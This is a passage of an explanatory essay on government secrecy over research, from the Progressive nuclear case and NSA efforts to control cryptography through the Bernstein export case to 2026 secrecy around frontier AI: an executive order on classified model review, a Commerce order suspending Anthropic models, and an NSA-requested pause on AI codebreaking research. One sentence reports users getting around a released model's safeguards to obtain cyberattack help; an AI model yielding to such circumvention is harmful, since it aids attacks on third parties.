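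His comparison also left out the harm done by the lawsuit itself, though the affidavits had already confirmed the article by the time he ruled. If he had refused the injunction on 26 March, readers would have had both Morland's text and the government's assurance that it was correct. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the officials who decided to sue on 8 March. They could have stayed silent, as their own rules required of cleared employees when secrets appeared in print.

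Not suing would also have carried a risk, because officials believed the article was dangerous and other writers might have concluded that the government would not enforce the Act. But several reviewers already had copies of the draft, so officials had little reason to expect an injunction to keep it secret for long. The lawsuit also led Rotow to the Los Alamos reports, which were more detailed than the article, and prompted Hansen to write his letter. Even if the government only wanted to protect the secret, it would probably have done better not to sue.

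## Attempts to control research on cryptography, 1977–1999

In January 1979, two months before Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from printing Morland's article, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly argued that the government had too little power over private research on codes. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects the American government's own. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) illustrates the value of codebreaking with examples of American codebreakers reading Japanese messages before the victory at Midway in 1942 and learning Soviet negotiating positions during the arms talks of 1972.

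Hardly anyone outside the government had needed strong codes until the 1970s, when banks and companies began sending valuable data between computers. University researchers also took up cryptography, the science of making codes, in that decade. Officials feared that foreign governments would learn from published papers that their own codes were weak and replace them, or would find ways to attack American codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030, so one damaging paper could matter for decades. As in nuclear physics, people with no access to classified information could discover something the government wanted to keep secret.

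Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published in 1976, was the discovery that worried officials most. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and keeps a second key private to decrypt them. Strangers can therefore communicate in secret without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a practical version.

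### A warning about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning a symposium on cryptography. He warned that the institute and its speakers might be breaking export law. Meyer gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

Meyer was referring to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, under which the State Department licenses arms exports. The regulations treated code machines as munitions and covered unclassified "technical data" about them. Disclosing such data to a foreigner counted as an export, so a conference talk could require a license. A willful violation could bring two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

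The institute held the symposium anyway, and the government prosecuted nobody. Stanford's lawyers had told one graduate student that the university would pay to defend a professor but might not pay to defend him, so his adviser presented the paper for him.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the President's science adviser that the regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. The department did not publish this opinion, so researchers still had to worry about the regulations for almost two more years. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the opinion became public only in February 1980, at a congressional hearing.

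### Two secrecy orders

The government had a firmer legal basis for controlling patents. Congress first granted it power over private inventions in 1917, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power into peacetime. If the head of a defense agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the applicant to keep it secret. No court has to approve the order. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, sent 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Only 43 of the orders covered applications that had arrived without classification markings.

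George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with funding from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. A university-affiliated foundation applied for a patent on it, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order barred him from discussing the device with anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

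Davida could not easily obey the secrecy order. He told Congress that his department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. He was supposed to name the recipients, which would have brought his colleagues under the order too, and he worried about having to prove that he had not leaked anything himself.

The university's chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. The foundation never used the formal procedure for challenging the order. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978), which gives the foundation's side, credits the university administration's efforts. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, saying that a middle manager had made the decision and that the material had already appeared in print.

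In the second case, Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors in Seattle wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The NSA's reviewers disagreed about whether it was dangerous, and Inman personally chose secrecy, saying that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". After another public outcry, the Patent Office lifted the secrecy order in October 1978. The inventors claimed $2.5 million in compensation. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), a volume of hearings from the House Committee on Government Operations, records that the Army rejected the claim because the order had ended before the patent was ready to issue, so the patent had not been withheld.

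Both orders depended on a patent application. Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". A researcher who did not want a patent could therefore ignore the Act, so it gave the NSA much less power than the born-secret rule gave nuclear officials.

### Inman's proposal

Inman wanted to close this gap. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and the magazine reported that he would like authority similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act. In his speech the following January, he said that uncontrolled publication of cryptographic research posed "serious dangers".

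The safeguards he suggested would have made his law considerably narrower than the atomic one. It would have covered only a central core of critical information, and the government would have had to prove its case and obtain a court's approval. Anyone who lost money because of a restriction would have received compensation. But Pierce writes that the NSA's later proposals would have made it a crime to publish covered research without a license from the agency.

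Inman's bill failed. An NSA history called it "dead on arrival" for political reasons, according to a *Stanford Magazine* article quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014).

The case for the bill was hard to judge because the evidence was secret. Inman told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had cost the country vital information, but he could not describe them. Davida and David Kahn, a historian of codes, testified alongside him. Davida said that microprocessors made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine, so no one could restrict applications while leaving theory free. Scientists who wanted the McMahon bill to separate basic from technical information had faced the same difficulty in 1946.

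The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. It warned that regulations or agreements might give them that status if Congress did nothing.

### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. The group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek clearances, so they had to accept as a working hypothesis that some publications could endanger national security. In May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint.

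The group rejected a compulsory system, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended voluntary prepublication review, under which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as possible, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after an appeal. Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could be a first step toward a compulsory one.

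By late 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this procedure. It found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were resolved. Pierce wrote in 1984 that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. The number of papers does not support so strong a claim, since only a few dozen people worked in the field and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the count does not show how many authors took part. MIT already routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA, so a few institutions could have supplied most of the total.

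The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published. Voluntary review could not prevent this, because an author who knew a result was important had the most to gain from publishing it. If the NSA reviewed a paper while a journal was also considering it, other people would already have copies.

The government could put more pressure on researchers through their grants. In 1977 NSA officials told the National Science Foundation that a presidential directive gave them control over cryptographic work, but the foundation's lawyers had already looked for one and found none that covered research. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of Adleman's research itself. He refused, partly because he feared losing the money if the agency wanted to classify his work and he objected. The foundation then funded him on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay their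 publication for up to sixty days if asked. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording before he received his grant in September 1981.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

By then officials also worried about Soviet access to other American technology. In August 1982 they forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening export penalties. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Academy of Sciences panel warned that year that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

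President Reagan largely accepted this argument in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, excluding proprietary research, industrial development and product design. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, agencies must classify it. They may not restrict unclassified results in other ways, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes".

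NSDD-189 protected researchers from vague demands, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's telegram of 1950, to keep unclassified work quiet. But a president can revoke the directive without asking Congress, and its exception for statutes left the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws in force. The directive also did not protect companies' product development, and in the 1990s the dispute over cryptography moved from academic papers to software.

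### Export controls and the *Bernstein* case

In the early 1990s the US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer network to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle time on his colleagues' computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the Netscape web browser. It took eight days. Many American companies did not want to maintain separate versions of a product, so the export rules also weakened the encryption in software sold in the United States.

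The export rules treated source code, the form of a program that people write and read, differently in print than on disk. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing source code printed in the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials answered that he needed an arms export license. At first they appeared to apply this requirement even to his academic paper about the program. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton had meanwhile moved most encryption exports to the Commerce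 Department, whose new rules exempted printed source code but still restricted electronic copies. Patel ruled against the new rules too in 1997.

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for operating a computer and should not receive the same protection as a scientific article.

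This decision did not remain law, although many accounts say it established that code is speech. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Two weeks earlier the Clinton administration had announced that it would relax the controls, and in January 2000 it issued rules that let people post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. The appeals court then returned the case to Patel without deciding it. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

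Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. As in the *Progressive* case, the government changed its position before a higher court could settle the main question, this time by relaxing the rules for everyone.

### Why nuclear secrecy lasted longer

Enriched uranium and plutonium are expensive to make and comparatively easy to monitor, so governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons even after some of the design information gets out. An encryption program needs only an ordinary computer, so once a good method was in print, officials had no scarce material to control.

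Cryptography also had a large civilian market. Pierce cites an estimate that American banks were moving $400 billion a day by computer in the early 1980s. Banks needed strong codes for the same reason the government did, and Wallerstein points out that secrecy could harm national security if it left banks open to sabotage. No company had a similar need for weapon designs. But companies did want nuclear reactors, and in 1954 Congress loosened the rules, which suggests that commercial demand could weaken atomic secrecy too.

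Foreign researchers could supply what American companies were not allowed to export. The most popular American program for encrypting email, Pretty Good Privacy, used a cipher developed in Zurich, and in 2000 the United States government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard. Secrecy had also failed to keep the main discovery, public-key cryptography, from the public. British government cryptographers had invented it several years before the Americans published it, but Britain did not reveal this until 1997.

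The timing of the two attempts also mattered. In 1946 nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked under wartime secrecy, but Inman asked for new powers after the central ideas of public-key cryptography had appeared in open journals. He later told *Stanford Magazine* that he should have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available (quoted in Sean, 2015, *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*).

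The officials partly succeeded. Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption for years, although they could not stop the research. The Invention Secrecy Act also remained in force. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 5,520 secrecy orders, covering all kinds of technology, were in effect in September 2014.

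## Secrecy around frontier AI up to December 2026

In late 2026 the NSA intervened in cryptography again, because AI models were finding weaknesses in widely used codes. The models belonged to private companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, which with Google built the most capable public models of the time. No American law makes AI research as such secret from birth, but four kinds of secrecy restrict what researchers at these companies can know and say.

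| Kind of secrecy | Basis | Who cannot learn what | Who may not speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy | Contracts and trade-secret law | Outsiders, and often staff on other projects, cannot see unpublished methods and results | Employees, unless the company agrees |
| Nuclear secrecy | The Atomic Energy Act | Staff without a clearance cannot see the weapons information needed to judge a model's answers | Cleared testers |
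| Government review | Executive Order 14409 | The public and outside experts cannot see the test that decides which models the government reviews | Officials and anyone else who has seen the test |
| Classified use | Military and intelligence classification rules | Staff without a clearance cannot see what these customers do with a model | Cleared staff and the customers themselves |

### Company secrecy

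AI companies, like most technology firms, have employees sign confidentiality agreements. A company can sue someone who breaks one, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. But a company can publish its own secrets whenever it likes, while a weapons scientist has to wait for the government to declassify her work.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had restricted access to their models' findings about weaknesses in encryption and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. This amounts to a need-to-know rule. The companies were also adding safeguards to their internal models to keep them from helping to develop new attacks on common codes. Groves could forbid a physicist to ask a colleague a question, but these safeguards can also hinder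 a researcher who uses the models to work out the answer herself.

Companies also delay the release of whole models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The company said it wanted to give people time to assess the model, and its policy director, Jack Clark, warned that such technology could soon spread disinformation. In April 2026 Anthropic let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The model had reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades.

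Some observers dismissed the restricted release as a publicity stunt. RUSI thinks these companies have long combined marketing with real concern about harm. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a delayed release, because the delay also keeps them from testing the company's claims about its model. Even security researchers with early access have complained that they do not understand what kind of access they have or how far it lets them test the model.

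### Nuclear knowledge in AI models

In *AI "Born Secret"*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the born-secret rule can apply to AI models too. They write that a model that explained how to build a bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources, as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could then subpoena the developer in order to evaluate the model's outputs.

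What counts as secret in an AI model may depend on who holds its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The weights themselves, or the part of them that holds the nuclear information, might then be secret from the moment training put the information there. The company could not undo the release, because other people would already have copies.

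For the Act's more serious offenses, prosecutors would have to show that a company at least had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren more or less assumed this of the editors once he decided that Morland's article was dangerous. They suggest that a court could assume the same of AI companies, especially those that have publicly warned of nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. If so, a company that published a frank risk assessment would be supplying evidence against itself, and its lawyers would have a reason to keep its safety researchers quiet.

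Zhang and Henderson probably overstate the risk when they see a "high chance" of liability for a model that assembles nuclear information from public sources. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, as they acknowledge, and it concerned editors who knew exactly what they were about to print. A developer may not know that its model can give a user a dangerous answer. The case for liability is stronger when a company has tested its model, seen the problem and released it anyway.

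The Act most directly limits what AI researchers can know when a model is tested for weapons secrets. Only someone who knows the real designs can reliably question the model and judge its answers, and that person needs a clearance. She cannot show the company's uncleared engineers any questions that contain Restricted Data. She also cannot tell them which answers were correct, because that would confirm the information. The engineers may learn only that the model did badly in some area, and then have to correct the fault without being allowed to see it.

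A few large companies can settle such matters in private talks with the government, but Zhang and Henderson warn that this will not work for smaller developers who reach the same level later. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear evaluation procedure. They also question whether governments should restrict information at all if an ordinary person's AI model can reconstruct the secrets. Governments could instead concentrate on controlling later steps in building a weapon, such as obtaining the nuclear material.

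### Review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure AI models' ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

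The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The order makes this access subject to nondisclosure requirements but does not specify whom they bind. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models.

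The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a model's developers have no right to learn how it scored.

Critics have compared this to approving medicines by a secret method. RUSI contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers publicly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly simplifies the order, since other agencies help develop the benchmark, but they too work in secret within the government. There are also no public criteria for becoming a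 trusted partner, although the status brings early access to the most advanced models.

The commentary in Semafor defended the secrecy. It argued that the real purpose was to give officials a head start on what was coming, which could help with both attack and defense in computer networks, and that a government would want to keep that private anyway. It added that the government was not hiding a finished method for certifying models as safe, because nobody had one yet.

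This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret. A list of them would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to pass. That reason does not explain why the procedure must also be secret. The government could publish the deadlines, the reasons it may ask for a delay, and a way to appeal without revealing the questions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which research centers that already do classified work for the Defense Department would check the evaluation standards, and officials would keep the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian technical standards, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

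The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name his sources or the models. If he is right, the government was making licensing decisions that the order does not authorize, and the public could not know how many.

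### The export-control order of June 2026

Ten days after the executive order, the government acted without a company's agreement. On 9 June Anthropic had publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The government had seen Fable 5 before its release. Reports then appeared that users could get around the safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

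The letter, which RUSI quotes, also applied to "foreign national Anthropic employees", so an engineer from Canada or India could have helped build Fable 5 and then lost the right to use it at work.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on users' citizenship.

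The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model. Earlier controls had mostly dealt with chips and computing hardware. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, and HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get a company faster results than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day, but it meant that Anthropic, which had the strongest case, did not ask a judge whether the order was lawful. One of its customers, a legal technology firm called Legion whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue.

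The order restricted the use of a product and did not forbid anyone to speak. But it put pressure on companies to comply with the voluntary review. The same month, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites, the administration asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 in stages, first to a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI had just seen its competitor go offline and would have found the request hard to refuse.

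### Classified customers

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with the company's models. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". HSF Kramer reports that the government responded to Anthropic's attempt to set limits by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Anthropic sued, and at the end of June HSF Kramer expected a resolution in the late summer or fall. Around the time of the designation, the government also proposed contract terms that would let it freely use every AI tool it bought. After a G7 meeting in June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security.

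The government can reasonably argue that an elected president and Congress are responsible for military operations, and that a supplier that can forbid lawful uses has a kind of veto that voters never gave it. This argument is weaker for secret uses, because courts, legislators and journalists can test whether surveillance is lawful only if they know about it.

Secrecy can also prevent an AI company's staff from finding out whether a customer keeps to the contractual limits on a model's use, even if they know the company's policy and can argue about it in public. A customer that runs the model on a classified network can keep the questions and answers from staff who have no clearance. An employee with a clearance still sees only what her own task requires, and she may not tell her colleagues if she sees the customer breaking the agreement.

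AI engineers will learn about some uses of their models from the news. RUSI mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation that took Nicolás Maduro out of Venezuela, and HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. An engineer who worked on such a model would probably have read about these uses when everyone else did, much as staff at Los Alamos could hear about Hiroshima on the radio.

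### The cryptography findings and the pause

All four kinds of secrecy depend on someone already knowing what needs protecting. In 2026 the companies' own models began to produce results that the government wanted to keep secret. According to the joint statement that Anthropic published, teams at both companies discovered flaws in codes that secure internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics of the codes, so they have existed as long as the codes have. The companies said they promptly reported the flaws to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

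Most of what is known about the following months comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei writes that private talks between the administration and the companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

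Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had come to a virtual standstill in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied. The New York Times, also citing unnamed sources, had already reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. That arrangement would have left the companies' other researchers knowing less about the results than the NSA did.

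The silence did not last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some new algorithms would break codes in current use. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early rumor came from people misreading Aaronson. Some of them believed AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. Aaronson made roughly the kind of inference Flerov did from the missing papers on uranium, and he was right that the companies had unpublished results.

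On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption. It described a theoretical attack on standards meant to resist future quantum computers, and independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic had shared these findings privately earlier that month. She argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Many readers thought the lattice papers were the secret discovery, but the companies later said the two were unrelated.

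### The warning of 2 December

On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call to move faster.

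Nobody said which codes were weak, though the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods that operators should find and remove, including some that secure ordinary websites (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had been briefed but could not give all the details. He told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA. The next day NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a statement that named no algorithms.

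Soghoian (2026), a security researcher, complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this left the public to work from small clues. He wrote that, as he understood it, the people who knew the findings were sworn to secrecy and, if they spoke, risked losing access to information about the most important event of their careers. Such a penalty can be imposed without a law, and it is most effective against the experts who could explain the problem most clearly. Academic cryptographers said little, and Soghoian found that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, an agency that many of them distrust.

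Officials had reason to withhold details, because an attacker who knows which code is weak knows where to search, and replacing codes across the internet takes years. But an urgent warning reveals a good deal even without details, as Hiroshima had revealed that a bomb was possible. Foreign researchers now knew that an AI model could find such weaknesses, and they could infer from Prince's advice where to look first. Ordinary users knew only that something was wrong. *AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

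On 5 December the companies and the administration tried again with coordinated statements. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly confirmed the discoveries and said these did not affect the post-quantum standards. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. An unnamed official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

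### Altman, Goldwasser and the value of a pause

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role. He called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it should determine how such work is done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. He did not confirm the pause in these remarks. Geo News reports that OpenAI otherwise declined to comment, and that the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond.

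Two days earlier, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had taken the other side. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) defended stress-testing codes as a way to strengthen them. The joint statement paraphrases her as saying that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies cited her with approval while announcing new limits on their models. According to the unnamed sources, both had already stopped the research by then.

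This objection leaves out that a pause protects against theft, which by VandeHei's account was one of the officials' fears. Spies cannot steal a result that nobody has produced. But a pause does not prevent independent discovery, and the timing supports Goldwasser's position. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to safer codes, and most organizations have less money and expertise. If the 90-day estimate is even roughly right, foreign researchers could find the weaknesses well before most users are protected. A short delay while defenders prepare is therefore much easier to justify than an indefinite one.

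### Proposed clearances and a first look

The two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering further restrictions, including requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency might also require a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed codebreaking and limit what commercial users could do with AI to search for weaknesses. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

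It would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the government gave up most of its export rules in the 1990s. The government often requires clearances for secret work it pays for, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The legal basis is also unclear. Ordinary classification would not normally cover these results, because private companies produced them by testing their own models. A company could accept the rules in a contract, or the government could threaten export controls again. Otherwise, officials would probably need something like the power over private research that Admiral Inman failed to get from Congress.

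Foreign researchers would lose the most. AI companies employ them all over the world and would have to seek exemptions or keep the work for American staff. One of the sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work so that they could no longer read it, much as Szilard could not discuss his own idea with friends in 1942.

Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". He was praising the early contacts with the companies and the public warning, which gave defenders some notice. A clearance rule would shut out some of the cryptographers best able to check whether the replacement codes are safe.

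## What a state-run AI project would let its researchers know and say

The clearances that the NSA was considering in late 2026 would have covered only codebreaking. In a state-run AI project, where a government owns or directs the development of frontier AI, nearly everyone who built the models would need a clearance. The United States had not started such a project by December 2026, but several proposals describe how one might treat its staff.

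### Proposals for a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expected that work to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, describes a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The military would not necessarily employ them. He thought AI companies and cloud providers might form a joint venture with the government and work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

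The researchers would accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". They would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that such sites ban phones and fitness trackers in some zones, and that few people have access to more than one working area. The Situational Awareness chapter *Lock Down the Labs* adds "rigid information siloing", or compartmentalization. Aschenbrenner thinks that probably only dozens of people at a company need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works. He also lists the power to threaten leakers with prison among the government's advantages over a private firm.

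Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, though he also calls the project the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that by treating AI as a matter of national security, he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, which MeriTalk describes as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters reported that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The recommendation covered contracts and priority for supplies but not what the staff could know or say.

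*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes into much more detail about staff. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists. Under the security measures they describe, investigators would check where researchers' relatives live and where the researchers have traveled, and staff would hand over their personal phones and laptops for review. The research would move to new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to eavesdrop. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, so the government would also need a way to clear foreigners. An executive order would let companies dismiss people who failed the checks. The published version redacts part of the passage on powers that could help the government deal with those people.

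### What company staff can say now

In 2026 AI researchers could criticize their employers quite openly. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Unlike the scientists at Chicago in 1945, none of these people had to hide what they worked on.

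The companies did not always tolerate this. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. Harris and Harris write that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. They also quote a former researcher who said companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

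Since January 2026 a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has protected some of these employees, those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not protect interviews with newspapers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

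### One warning under two sets of rules

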